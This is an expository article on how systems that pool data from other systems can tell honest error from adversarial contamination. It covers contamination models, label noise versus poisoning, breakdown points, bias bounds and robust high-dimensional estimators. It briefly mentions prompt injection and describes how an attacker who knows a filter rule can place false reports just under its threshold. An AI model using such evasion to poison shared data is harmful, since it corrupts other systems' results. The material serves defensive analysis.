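# Telling honest error from adversarial contamination in data shared between AI systems

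## Shared data and the models of how it goes wrong

Data is contaminated when it contains values that do not come from the process it should describe. AI systems increasingly encounter contaminated data as they take in what other systems produce. Systems share data in several ways. One company's software sends measurements to another's. A developer trains a language model on text that an earlier model wrote. Several hospitals train one diagnostic model together, each sending in model adjustments computed from its own patients' records. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task by taking steps on its own, asks three other agents for the price of a part and places an order based on their answers.

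Some of the data that AI systems share will be wrong, and it usually has no record of where it came from or how it was changed. Suppose a system looks up a part that costs $40 and gets back a price of $4,000. The same number could come from a database that stores prices in cents, a seller hoping someone will overpay, or a rival who altered the page to spoil the comparison.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) traces robust statistics, the statistical study of contaminated data, to the 1960s. Computer scientists later built a parallel theory for machines that learn from labelled examples. Work in both traditions starts from a contamination model, a precise statement of which data may change, how they may change, and how much the party changing them knows.

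### Honest error, attack and the case between

*AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, lists accidents and attacks together. NASA's $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in the Martian atmosphere in 1999 because a Lockheed Martin program gave thrust figures in pound-seconds and NASA's navigation program treated them as newton-seconds. In 2018, faulty sensor data led an automated flight-control system on a Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed. In 2020, Russian hackers got into the process SolarWinds used to package its software. Their code went out to 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, and nobody detected it for 14 months. Since 2023, attackers have used prompt injection, hiding instructions in emails, documents and websites that AI assistants have carried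 out as if they were legitimate commands.

The essay classes both the broken 737 sensor and prompt injection as failures of input integrity, because in both cases bad data came in from outside. This grouping is sensible for someone deciding where to put the checks, but it leaves out intent, which needs its own terms.

An honest error is a wrong value that a source produces without intent to mislead. It may be random, like the jitter in a cheap thermometer's readings. It may be systematic, as when every thrust figure for the Mars Climate Orbiter was off by the same factor of about 4.45. Several sources may also share an error, for example when two models learn the same mistake from the same web page. Adversarial contamination consists of wrong values chosen by someone who wants to change the receiver's result.

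Self-interested misreporting falls between honest error and adversarial contamination. The source deliberately gives a false value, but its goal is something other than a wrong result at the receiving end. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, give the example of people who hide their real opinion when answering an election poll. They give false answers to protect their privacy, and the bad forecast is a side effect. An agent that overstates its accuracy to win a job is in the same position. Bateni and Dalalyan's other example is a central office that adds up vote counts from constituencies, a few of which have rigged theirs. This is adversarial because the riggers want a different total. The paper's mathematics treats both the false poll answers and the rigged counts as outliers.

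### A few terms from statistics

Suppose five systems report the temperature of one room as 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. The mean is the sum divided by the number of reports, here 20. The median is the middle value when the reports are sorted, also 20. The variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean, here (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. Its square root, about 1.4 degrees, is the standard deviation, written σ. The number of reports is n, and the contamination rate ε is the fraction that is corrupted. If only the 22 came from a broken thermometer, ε is one fifth.

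Statisticians treat clean reports as independent draws from a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value. An estimator is a method for using the draws to estimate some true quantity. The mean of n clean reports, for example, typically misses the truth by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single report. If σ is 1.4 degrees, the typical error is 0.14 degrees with a hundred reports and 0.014 with ten thousand. An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as data accumulate. Contamination can make an estimator inconsistent. If part of the data stays wrong however much arrives, ten thousand reports may give no better an estimate than a thousand.

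### The models, from weakest to strongest

A contamination model has to settle who or what picks the corrupted points, who or what picks their values, and what the chooser knows.

Under **independent random error**, chance determines which reports are wrong and by how much, each report's error is unrelated to the others, and the errors average out to zero. A sensor that reads 0 whenever it fails does not fit this model, even if it fails at random, because its errors are all in the same direction.

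In **mean-shift contamination**, the adversary chooses where bad reports are centred, but chance decides which reports are bad. Let μ be the true value and y the ordinary random spread of a clean report. The receiver gets μ + y with probability 1−ε and z + y with probability ε, where z is a wrong centre chosen by the adversary. Bad reports therefore vary around their centres in the same way as clean ones. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which the spread follows a bell curve, and places the model among natural kinds of noise between the random and the fully adversarial. The adversary in that paper may choose a different wrong centre for every report, but must fix the centres before the reports are drawn. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*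 (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to spreads of many other shapes. Requiring bad reports to have the same spread as clean ones restricts the adversary enough to keep consistent estimation possible for the bell curve.

**Huber contamination**, named after the statistician Peter Huber, drops the matching jitter. Each report comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1−ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so that the receiver in effect draws from the mixture

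(1−ε)P + εQ.

The corrupted values come from a distribution Q, which can produce a single absurd number, a range of plausible ones, the stuck sensor's zeros, or anything else. The adversary chooses Q once and cannot change it, and the points to be corrupted are selected at random. Consistent estimation of the mean is then impossible.

In Huber's model the number of bad reports is random, which matters when the total number of reports, n, is small. With ε at 0.1 and ten reports, the expected number of bad ones is one, but there is about a 7% chance of three or more. Bateni and Dalalyan compare the model with a version that fixes the number of outliers, using the fact that the chance of exceeding twice the expected number is at most e^(−nε/3). For a thousand reports and the same ε, that chance is less than one in a hundred trillion.

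**Oblivious contamination** lets the adversary coordinate the false values. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an adversary choosing εn positions in the data set, and a value for each, before the clean reports come in and fill the remaining positions. Under Huber's model, each bad value is a separate draw from Q, but here fifty fake reviewers can agree on ratings spread so evenly that no single rating stands out. The adversary may know the clean distribution and the receiver's method in full, but it does not know which clean values will be drawn.

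**Total-variation contamination** changes the distribution the data are drawn from rather than the data set itself. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The adversary may replace the original distribution P with any P′ within distance ε of it, and the receiver gets n independent draws from P′. In effect, the adversary can move up to ε of the probability from some values to others. Diakonikolas and Kane note that this is strictly stronger than Huber's model. The extra strength comes from the adversary's ability to remove probability from values it chooses.

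In **strong contamination**, also called adaptive contamination, the adversary inspects the whole clean sample, then replaces up to εn points of its choice with any values it likes. Both the choice of points and the new values can depend on every clean value. Bateni and Dalalyan call this model adversarial contamination, though the name refers to the adversary's level of power and doesn't imply any test of intent.

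| Model | Who or what picks the corrupted points | Who or what picks their values | What the chooser knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random error | Chance | Chance | No chooser |
| Mean-shift | Chance | The adversary sets the centre; chance adds the usual spread | Clean distribution and method, not the draws |
| Huber | Chance | Chance, from a distribution the adversary sets | Clean distribution and method, not the draws |
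| Oblivious | The adversary, beforehand | The adversary, beforehand and in concert | Clean distribution and method, not the draws |
| Total variation | The adversary, by type of value, beforehand | Chance, from the altered distribution | Clean distribution and method, not the draws |
| Strong (adaptive) | The adversary, afterwards | The adversary, afterwards | Everything, including the clean sample |

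### Adding points and removing them

Diakonikolas and Kane classify adversaries by whether they see the clean data and whether they can add false points, remove true ones, or do both. Removal alone can do a good deal of damage, even though everything left in the data is true. For example, a hundred response times of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 milliseconds have a mean of 50.5. Deleting the ten slowest lowers the mean to 45.5, while deleting ten at random leaves it unchanged on average.

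Diakonikolas and Kane also describe an extreme case in which a source reports the true mean in a fraction ε of its reports, and the rest scatter so finely that no other value ever repeats. With clean data, the receiver can easily find the mean by waiting for a repeat. But an adversary who can remove a fraction ε of the data can remove exactly the reports that give the mean, leaving no information about it.

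Several of the models differ in whether the adversary chooses which true data to remove or removes it at random. An oblivious adversary overwrites positions fixed in advance, and since the clean draws that would have landed there are no different from the rest, it removes true data at random. Canonne and colleagues point out that this adversary could equally be defined as one that only adds points. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) likewise contrasts the strong model's adversary, which inspects points' values before discarding them, with an additive one, which in effect discards points at random. The total-variation adversary falls between the two because it cannot look at the sample but can decide beforehand to remove slow response times, for example.

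This also means that the models are only partly ordered by strength. Huber contamination is weaker than both the oblivious and the total-variation models, and the strong model is stronger than all three, give or take chance variation in the number of bad points. The oblivious and total-variation models can't be ranked against each other, because each allows something the other doesn't. An oblivious adversary can coordinate its false values, which total-variation contamination rules out by making every draw independent, while a total-variation adversary can thin out a chosen part of the clean data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) uses "oblivious" more broadly, for any adversary who commits before the draw, and its leading example is the total-variation model.

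### The same ladder for labelled data

Much training data consists of labelled examples, such as an email marked "spam" or "not spam", or a scan marked "tumour" or "clear". Corruption can affect the label, the example itself, or both, and learning theorists have a name for each case. The survey chapter *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, November 2026) describes these cases for data with two possible labels.

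Under random classification noise, every label flips with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Under Massart noise, the probability varies between examples but stays under a fixed ceiling that is also below one half. This is closer to how people err, since an expert will mislabel a borderline scan more often than an obvious one. In both models, labels flip at random rather than by anyone's choice.

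Under malicious noise, an adversary gets a chance to corrupt each clean example, independently with probability ε. It may replace both the content and the label with anything, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. In a milder version, malicious classification noise, the adversary can change only the label. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the complete data set and chooses which examples to corrupt, rather than having them selected at random.

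Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, identify two advantages that the nasty adversary has over the malicious one. It can remove true examples it chooses, while the malicious adversary in effect only adds false examples to a random selection of true ones. It also sees the whole dataset, while the malicious adversary sees only the examples drawn so far. Diakonikolas and Kane sort the statistical models by the same two differences. Blanc and Valiant observe that nasty noise is the same as strong contamination. Malicious noise is close to Huber's model with an adversary who learns a little as the data come in.

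### Noise and poisoning

Data poisoning usually means deliberate tampering with the data a system learns from. Diochnos uses the term more narrowly, for attacks in which the attacker has a budget of changes from the outset and chooses the targets. He distinguishes this from noise, which enters while the data are being generated. With noise, chance determines whether each example can be tampered with, and nobody sets a total in advance.

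His illustration has ten examples, with opportunities for noise at the fourth, fifth, sixth and tenth. Under random classification noise, all four labels flip. Under malicious classification noise, the adversary may flip all, some or none of the four, and may base each decision on what came before, but it cannot change the other six. A poisoner allowed any four changes could instead choose the first, second, third and seventh examples, if those mattered most to what the learner learns.

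By this test, nasty noise is poisoning despite its name, and Diochnos classifies it that way. Malicious noise has two versions. He counts it as noise when a coin flip for each example decides whether the adversary may corrupt it, and as poisoning when the adversary has a budget of examples to corrupt and can choose which ones. An adversary who is trying to ruin the result can therefore still fall under "noise", as long as chance decides which examples it may corrupt.

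Elsewhere in the chapter, Diochnos does consider intent. He sorts label errors into three groups: those that occur completely at random, those whose rate depends on the data, and those an adversary may choose. He reserves "not at random" for the last group. An earlier scheme by Frénay and Verleysen, which he cites, also applies that phrase to honest label errors if their rate depends on features of the example. An expert's honest errors on borderline scans are therefore "at random" in Diochnos's scheme but "not at random" in the earlier one.

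### Power and knowledge, not motive

Blanc and Valiant write most of these models in one notation, which does not represent intent. They assign a cost ρ(x, y) to each possible change from a true value x to a reported value y, and the average cost over the n points may not exceed 1. If every change has cost 1/ε, then at most εn points can change, which is strong contamination. If changing a label has cost 1/ε and changing content has infinite cost, the adversary can only relabel. If the limit allows only changes to a blank, the adversary can only delete. The definition must also specify whether the adversary sees the sample before choosing its changes. A guarantee proved under such a model covers every pattern of corruption within the cost limit, whether a person or a broken cable produced it.

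A blind attacker and a blind fault can therefore be mathematically identical. Suppose that 3% of the pages in a collection of training text are gibberish. A file converter may have garbled them, or a vandal may have posted the same gibberish without knowing what else the collection would hold. In both cases, Huber's model describes the text as coming from a mixture with ε = 0.03 and the same Q.

Many honest faults lie above the bottom of the ladder. Diochnos gives an example that bears directly on systems that learn from one another. Developers often let a trained model label fresh data and then train on those pseudo-labels. If the labeling model has a systematic bias in some part of its domain, it may get more than half of the labels there wrong. Random classification noise and Massart noise both require error rates below one half everywhere, so neither covers this honest fault. Class-conditional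 noise can sometimes accommodate it, because it has a separate error rate for each of the two true labels and typically requires only that the two rates add up to less than one.

Faults can also remove data selectively. A monitoring service that drops any request running past its time limit deletes the slow ones, and neither Huber's model nor the oblivious one allows for that. If a full disk makes a logging program keep only the 900 smallest of every 1,000 results, the loss depends on the whole sample, and only the strong model covers it. The Mars orbiter's mix-up of units was an innocent error, but it made every figure wrong, so ε was 1. Even the strong model excludes that case, because all of these contamination models need a clean majority.

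Attackers often have little power. Someone who can post web pages but cannot delete other people's can only add data. Someone who controls one sensor out of fifty and cannot read the others is oblivious, even if hostile. The receiver cannot determine which model applies just from knowing whether an error was malicious or innocent.

Motive affects which of the corruptions a model allows are likely to occur. Suppose a receiver averages a hundred price reports after discarding any more than three standard deviations from the usual price, and five of the reports are false. An attacker who knows the rule will put all five 2.9 standard deviations from the usual price, on the same side, and shift the average by about 0.15 standard deviations. A currency bug could do the same, but only by accident. More often its errors will scatter and partly cancel, or be so large that the filter removes them.

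## How many bad reports an average or a median survives

Suppose 100 systems report the same quantity and the receiver wants one estimate of it. Clean reports follow a normal distribution centred on the true value with standard deviation σ. The receiver could take the mean of the reports or their median, which for 100 reports is the average of the two middle values.

When every report is clean, the mean is more precise than the median. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is σ/√n, or 0.10σ for n = 100 reports. The median's standard error is roughly 1/(2f√n), where f is the height of the density curve at its centre. For a normal distribution, f is about 0.4/σ, which gives 0.125σ. A receiver who uses the median needs about 157 clean reports to match the precision of a mean of 100.

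Now suppose ten of the systems develop an honest fault. Their reports still centre on the truth, but with a standard deviation of 10σ. The variances of independent reports add up, so the variance of the mean is

(90 × σ² + 10 × 100σ²)/100² = 0.109σ²,

and its standard error is 0.33σ, more than three times what it was. The median's standard error rises only to 0.14σ. The wild reports fall on both sides of the middle in roughly equal numbers, and it makes no difference to the median how far out they fall.

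Even one such fault among the 100 raises the mean's standard error to 0.14σ, above the median's 0.13σ. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, puts the typical rate of gross errors in real data between 1% and 10%.

If an attacker controls the ten systems and makes each report the truth plus 10σ, the mean moves by 10 × 10σ/100 = 1.0σ. The median moves by about 0.14σ. The false reports take the top ten places, so the median of all 100 falls between the 50th and 51st of the 90 clean reports. About five ninths of the clean distribution lies below that point, which puts it 0.14σ above the truth. The median also has its usual random scatter of about 0.13σ. Raising the false reports to +1,000σ would move the mean by 100σ and leave the median unchanged.

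Ten honest systems would do the same damage if they shared a conversion bug that made every report 10σ too high. These errors shift the mean more than the scattered faults do because all ten are in the same direction.

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It discards a fixed number of the smallest and largest reports and averages the rest. The table includes one that discards ten reports from each end.

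| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, all 100 clean | 0.10σ | 0.103σ | 0.125σ |
| Standard error, 10 scattered faults | 0.33σ | 0.12σ | 0.14σ |
| Shift, 10 reports at +10σ | 1.0σ | 0.21σ | 0.14σ |
| Shift, 10 reports at +1,000σ | 100σ | 0.21σ | 0.14σ |
| Bad reports needed for an unlimited shift | 1 | 11 | 50 |

The trimmed mean does slightly better than the median against scattered faults but worse against the attack. In the attack, it discards all ten false reports but also the ten lowest clean ones, so the reports it keeps are too high on average. A receiver who knew the cause of the errors could choose between the trimmed mean and the median accordingly, but would gain much less from that choice than from switching from the ordinary mean to either one.

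### The breakdown point

The last row of the table gives each estimator's breakdown point as a count. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis and developed it in a 1971 paper. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel recalls that he already had a linear approximation for the effect of a little contamination and wanted some indication of how much contamination the approximation could cover. The simplest indication he could think of was the nearest point at which the estimate goes to infinity.

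Hampel's definition concerned distributions, in effect unlimited data. David Donoho and Peter Huber published a version for finite samples in 1983, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, set out as follows. Take a sample x of n reports and an estimator T. Let y be any sample that differs from x in at most k reports. The breakdown point is

(1/n) × the smallest k for which |T(x) − T(y)| has no upper limit.

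This is the strong contamination model with k = εn.

For the mean, k = 1. Adding an amount c to a single report moves the mean by c/n, and c has no limit. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

For a trimmed mean that discards g reports from each end, k = g + 1. If g or fewer reports are bad, trimming removes every bad report that lies above or below all the clean ones, so the remaining reports are all within the clean reports' range. If g + 1 bad reports lie above all the clean ones, one remains after trimming. In the example, an eleventh false report at +1,000σ would be one of the 80 that remain, and would move the trimmed mean by about 12.5σ.

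For the median of 100 reports, which is the average of the 50th and 51st in order, k = 50. With 49 bad reports, both of those values are still within the range of the clean ones. With 50 bad reports at the top, the 51st is bad and pulls the median with it. For n reports, k is (n+1)/2 rounded down, as Davies and Gather state in *The Breakdown Point* (2007).

Some authors define the breakdown point by the largest number of bad reports an estimator can tolerate, rather than the smallest number that can break it. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use this convention, under which the mean has a breakdown point of 0 and the median of 100 reports has 0.49. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) likewise gives 0.4 for the median of ten reports, where the other convention gives 0.5.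 The two conventions always differ by 1/n, which matters only for small samples.

Discarding suspicious reports before averaging may not protect the mean. A common rule discards any report more than three standard deviations from the mean, with both figures computed from the reports themselves. Suppose ten of the 100 reports are all a distance L above the average of the clean ones. They raise the overall mean by 0.1L, so each of them is 0.9L away from it. But they also raise the standard deviation to more than 0.3L, so they are always within three standard deviations of the mean and the rule never discards them, however large L is. Hampel recalls that breakdown points explained why various rejection rules performed poorly, including some poor performance that had been unsuspected until then.

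### Why one half is the limit

No translation-equivariant estimator can have a higher breakdown point than the median. An estimator is translation equivariant if adding a constant c to every report adds c to the estimate. This is a natural requirement. For example, if 100 thermometers switch from Celsius to kelvin, the estimate should go up by 273.15.

The proof takes two altered versions of the same sample. Sample A has a large number c added to its last 50 reports, and sample B has c subtracted from its first 50. Each differs from the original in only 50 reports. A is also B with c added to every report, so the estimate from A must exceed the estimate from B by c. The original estimate must then be at least c/2 away from one of them. Since c has no limit, 50 bad reports can move the estimate any distance.

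Davies and Gather's 2005 paper gives an example with the six reports 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 + λ, 1.5 + λ and 1.8 + λ, where λ is large. Half the reports are bad, but the two halves are spaced identically, so nothing in the numbers shows which half to believe. If one report is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the spacing no longer matches, and an estimator could in principle use the difference to avoid breaking down on that sample. Hampel was unimpressed, since his original definition of the breakdown point also allows for small changes to every value, as from rounding. He guessed that under that definition such an estimator would have a breakdown point of 0.005.

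Estimators that don't shift by the same amount as the data can have a breakdown point above one half, though often in ways that are of little use. One that always returns "20 degrees" has a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather point out a more sensible option, which is to use prior knowledge of the possible range. If a room must be between −10 and 50 degrees, the receiver can take the median and cut it off at those limits. No number of bad reports can then send the estimate to infinity, though fifty can still send it to 50 degrees.

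The argument also assumes that any 50 of the reports could be the bad ones. A receiver with good reason to trust one source could ignore the other 99, but it would need information about the sources beyond the numbers they reported.

### How far an estimate moves before it breaks

The breakdown point is the contamination rate at which bad reports can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Below that rate, the maximum bias measures the damage. It is the furthest that contamination at rate ε can move the estimate when there is unlimited data and therefore no random scatter.

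Under Huber contamination, an attacker moves the median furthest by putting every bad report far out on the same side, say above. The median is then the point t at which the clean reports below it make up half of the total. If Φ(z) is the probability that a clean report falls below the truth plus z standard deviations, this means (1−ε)Φ(t/σ) = 1/2. The maximum bias is therefore

σ × Φ⁻¹(0.5/(1−ε)),

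a formula that Martin and Zamar (1991), in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, trace to Huber's 1964 work. It gives these values:

| Contamination rate ε | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum bias of the median | 0.013σ | 0.066σ | 0.14σ | 0.32σ | 0.57σ | 0.97σ | 2.1σ |

The mean's maximum bias is infinite at every one of these rates. The median's maximum bias grows slowly at first and then quickly. A receiver told only that the median "tolerates up to half" would miss this. With 40% of the reports bad, the median has not broken down, but it may be off by almost a full standard deviation, nearly as far as the ten reports at +10σ moved the mean.

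For small ε the bias is roughly linear, at about 1.25σ × ε. Hampel's rule of thumb is that such linear approximations are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The rule slightly overstates their accuracy for the median. At ε = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.125σ, but the true bias is 0.14σ. At ε = 0.25 it gives 0.31σ, but the true bias is 0.43σ.

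Huber proved in 1964 that no estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data has a smaller maximum bias than the median. But the median is less precise than the mean on clean data, with an efficiency of 64%, so the median of 100 clean reports is about as precise as the mean of 64. Martin and Zamar asked how much of that lost precision a receiver could regain without giving up much protection.

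Martin and Zamar's solution is very close to an estimator that Huber had proposed, which limits how much any one report can pull the result. It finds the value at which the reports' deviations add up to zero, after limiting each deviation to at most k in either direction. The result moves from the median towards the mean as k increases. Martin and Zamar found that accepting a maximum bias 10% larger than the median's raises efficiency to between 85% and 90%. In the 100-report example, this would increase the worst shift from 0.140σ to 0.154σ and cut the standard error on clean data from 0.125σ to about 0.107σ. That trade-off seems worthwhile, though their exact solution assumes that the receiver already knows σ.

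### A floor for every estimator

At a contamination rate of 0.1, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than the median's worst-case shift of 0.14σ, even with unlimited data.

To prove this, set σ = 1 and take two normal distributions, one centred at −0.14 and the other at +0.14. Call their density curves p and q, and let m be the higher of the two curves at each point. The area under m is 1 plus the total variation distance between the distributions. For normal distributions this far apart, that distance is 1/9. The area under m is therefore 10/9, and 0.9m has an area of exactly 1, which makes it a proper density. It can be written in two ways:

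0.9m = 0.9p + 0.9(m − p)

0.9m = 0.9q + 0.9(m − q).

Since m is never below p or q, the last term on each line is never negative, and its area is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. On the first line, 90% of the reports are clean with a true value of −0.14, and 10% are bad. On the second, the true value is +0.14 for the clean 90%, and a different 10% are bad. Both are cases of Huber contamination with ε = 0.1, and they produce exactly the same data.

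An estimator's answers depend only on the data, so they have the same distribution in both cases. The two true values are 0.28 apart, so any answer misses at least one of them by 0.14 or more. In at least one case, the estimator must therefore miss by 0.14 or more at least half the time. More data can't help, because the data have exactly the same distribution in both cases.

The same construction works at any contamination rate ε below one half. It allows the two normal distributions to be at most 2σ × Φ⁻¹(0.5/(1−ε)) apart, which is twice the median's maximum bias, so the median attains the floor at every such ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues outline this argument in their paper on mean-shift contamination, where restricting the form of the bad reports removes the floor.

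If the true value is −0.14, all the bad reports in this proof are above zero and most are between 0.5 and 2.5. There are plenty of clean reports in that range too, so a filter for extreme values would leave nearly all the bad ones in. With enough data, the mean and the median both settle at zero, 0.14 from the truth, because the curve 0.9m is symmetric about zero. The mean is still the worse choice because other arrangements of the bad reports can move it much further.

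The floor matters more as the number of reports grows. The median's standard error on clean data is about 1.25σ/√n, and its maximum bias is about 1.25σ × ε when ε is small. The two are equal when ε = 1/√n, which means √n of the reports are bad. That is ten bad reports out of 100, as in the example, or 1,000 out of a million (0.1%). Beyond that point, collecting more reports at the same rate of contamination does little to reduce the error.

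Huber judges that, for the sample sizes and contamination rates of practical interest, random variation usually matters more than this kind of bias. He also warns that a contamination rate of 1% has entirely different effects on samples of ten and of a thousand. Most samples of ten would contain no bad reports. His judgment is reasonable for a laboratory with a few dozen measurements, but in a system that pools millions of reports from other systems, the bias far outweighs random variation even if only 1% of the reports are bad.

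### What the count leaves out

The breakdown point is calculated for the worst possible arrangement of bad reports, which honest faults rarely produce. Suppose that 60 of the 100 systems have the scattered fault from the example, with reports centred on the truth and a spread of 10σ. The median is well past its breakdown point, yet its standard error is only about 0.27σ, compared with 0.78σ for the mean. But if 60 systems share one bug that adds 10σ, the median falls among their wrong reports.

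Huber thinks the breakdown point is most useful for small samples. When a large sample is heavily contaminated, the receiver may have enough bad reports to learn what they look like. He suggests that modelling the mixture of good and bad reports is then a better use of effort than blindly applying an estimator with a high breakdown point.

A guarantee based on the breakdown point also requires the receiver to assume a limit on the number of bad reports. For example, setting a trimmed mean to discard ten reports from each end assumes that at most ten are bad.

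Getting the limit slightly wrong can make a robust test useless or greatly increase the number of reports it needs. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study a receiver who must decide which of two known distributions produced the data. The standard robust test caps each report's influence at levels that depend on the assumed ε. They construct a pair of distributions, each with only three possible values, for which a tiny underestimate of ε ruins the test. As data accumulate, the sum of its two error probabilities approaches 1, which is no better than guessing. In other constructed examples, a tiny overestimate greatly increases the number of reports the receiver needs. The paper also proves that errors in ε of the order of ε² change the required number by at most a constant factor.

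The median avoids part of this problem because it can be computed without knowing ε, but stating its accuracy still requires a value for ε. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, point out that ε cannot be determined from the data under Huber contamination, since the bad reports may come from any distribution, including one that closely resembles the clean one. A receiver can assume an upper limit on ε, say 5%, and always allow for the worst case, but then the stated margin of error stays wide even if every report is clean.

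Luo and Gao found that an interval that stays valid when up to 5% of the reports are contaminated can still narrow when all of them happen to be clean, but its width can then shrink no faster than 1/√(log n) with n reports. For a receiver who knows the data are clean, the width shrinks like 1/√n. Starting from 100 reports, halving the width takes a total of 400 reports at the 1/√n rate and 100 million at the 1/√(log n) rate.

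Clean reports centred at zero look almost exactly like contaminated reports centred slightly above zero, with the bad 5% filling in the difference. The two cases differ only in the far tail, where reports are extremely rare. A receiver who suspects contamination therefore has to allow for extra error even when every report is clean.

These results describe how interval widths shrink as the number of reports grows very large. At realistic sizes, the crude approach can still give a narrower interval. For a million clean reports, Luo and Gao's formula for a 95% interval gives a width of about 0.9σ. If we instead take the median and allow for 5% contamination, the error bound in the same paper gives a width of about 0.26σ.

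Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, find the same split when the receiver estimates many quantities together. Not knowing ε makes the estimate essentially no less accurate, but it greatly reduces the accuracy the receiver can vouch for. To vouch for greater accuracy, the receiver needs a tighter limit on ε from outside the reports, for example from knowing how many of the 100 systems one company runs.

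## Estimating many quantities at once

So far each report has contained a single number. Suppose instead that each system reports the prices of 10,000 parts, and that clean reports of each price vary independently around the true price with standard deviation σ. The obvious method is to take the median for each part separately. If 10% of the reports are bad, an attacker can move one median by up to 0.14σ. The same bad reports can overstate every price, so the attacker can move all 10,000 medians by that much. The distance between the estimated price list and the true one is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or √10,000 × 0.14σ = 14σ.

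A receiver who looks up one price at a time can ignore this, since each price is only 0.14σ off. It matters when the receiver combines prices. For example, the total cost of the 10,000 parts would be off by 1,400σ. If the whole list were within 0.14σ of the truth in Euclidean distance, the total could be off by at most 14σ.

Diakonikolas and Kane show that, for normal data, some estimators can in principle keep the error of the whole list to order εσ, meaning at most a fixed multiple of εσ, however many quantities there are. One of these estimators computes medians in a great many directions and looks for a price list that fits them all. A direction is a weighted combination of the prices, with weights whose squares add up to 1, and it turns each report into a single number. In any one direction, the median of those numbers is off by only order εσ. But the number of directions grows exponentially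 with d, the number of quantities, and for 10,000 prices it has thousands of digits.

Faster alternatives lose accuracy as d grows. One is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) shows that the geometric median's error can also grow like √d.

Discarding distant reports doesn't solve the problem either. A clean price list is typically about 100σ from the truth, because the small errors in its 10,000 prices add up. An attacker can put the bad 10% of reports at the same distance, all in one direction. None of them is unusually far out, but together they move the mean by 10σ.

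### Two approaches from 2016

Before 2016, every known fast method could tolerate only a contamination rate that shrank towards zero as d grew. Two groups then solved the problem independently.

Lai and colleagues repeatedly halve the number of dimensions. Their algorithm discards reports that lie well outside the range of clean ones, then splits the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. With the distant reports gone, the remaining bad ones can't inflate the variance in every direction, so the ordinary mean is accurate in the low-variance half. The algorithm repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. For 10,000 quantities, this takes about 14 rounds.

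If clean data are normal with the same spread in every direction, the error is of order ε√(log d) × σ. For d = 10,000 quantities, √(log d) is about 3, while √d is 100. Lai and colleagues say their program processed 5,000 reports of 500 quantities each in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) eliminated the dependence on d. One of their two approaches uses convex optimisation to weight the reports, which takes polynomial time but is slow. The other is the filter, which Diakonikolas and Kane call the method of choice in practice.

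### How the filter works

Bad reports that are off in random directions mostly cancel in the mean. To move the mean far, they have to be off in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction.

Suppose a fraction ε of the reports moves the mean by δ in some direction. Those reports must be δ/ε away from the truth on average, since ε × δ/ε = δ. Their squared distances must then average at least (δ/ε)², so they contribute at least

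ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5σ, the bad reports are 5σ out on average and contribute 2.5σ², in a direction where the variance should be σ². The net increase is a little smaller, about 2.15σ², because the mean has moved towards the bad reports and they have taken the place of a tenth of the clean ones.

The filter uses this in five steps:

1. Discard any report so far from the others that a clean one would almost never be there.
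2. Compute the mean and the covariance of the remaining reports. The covariance is a d × d table that gives the variance in every direction.
3. Find the direction of largest variance. This is the table's top eigenvector, which standard numerical methods find without trying directions one by one.
4. If the variance in that direction is close to its expected value, stop and return the mean.
5. Otherwise, remove or downweight the reports that are most extreme in that direction, and go back to step 2.

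Stopping at step 4 is safe because bad reports can't move the mean far without raising the variance. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if no direction has a variance above (1+λ)σ², the error in the mean is at most on the order of √(ελ) × σ, plus a term for the damage an attacker can do without raising the variance. If ε and λ are both 0.1, √(ελ) is also 0.1.

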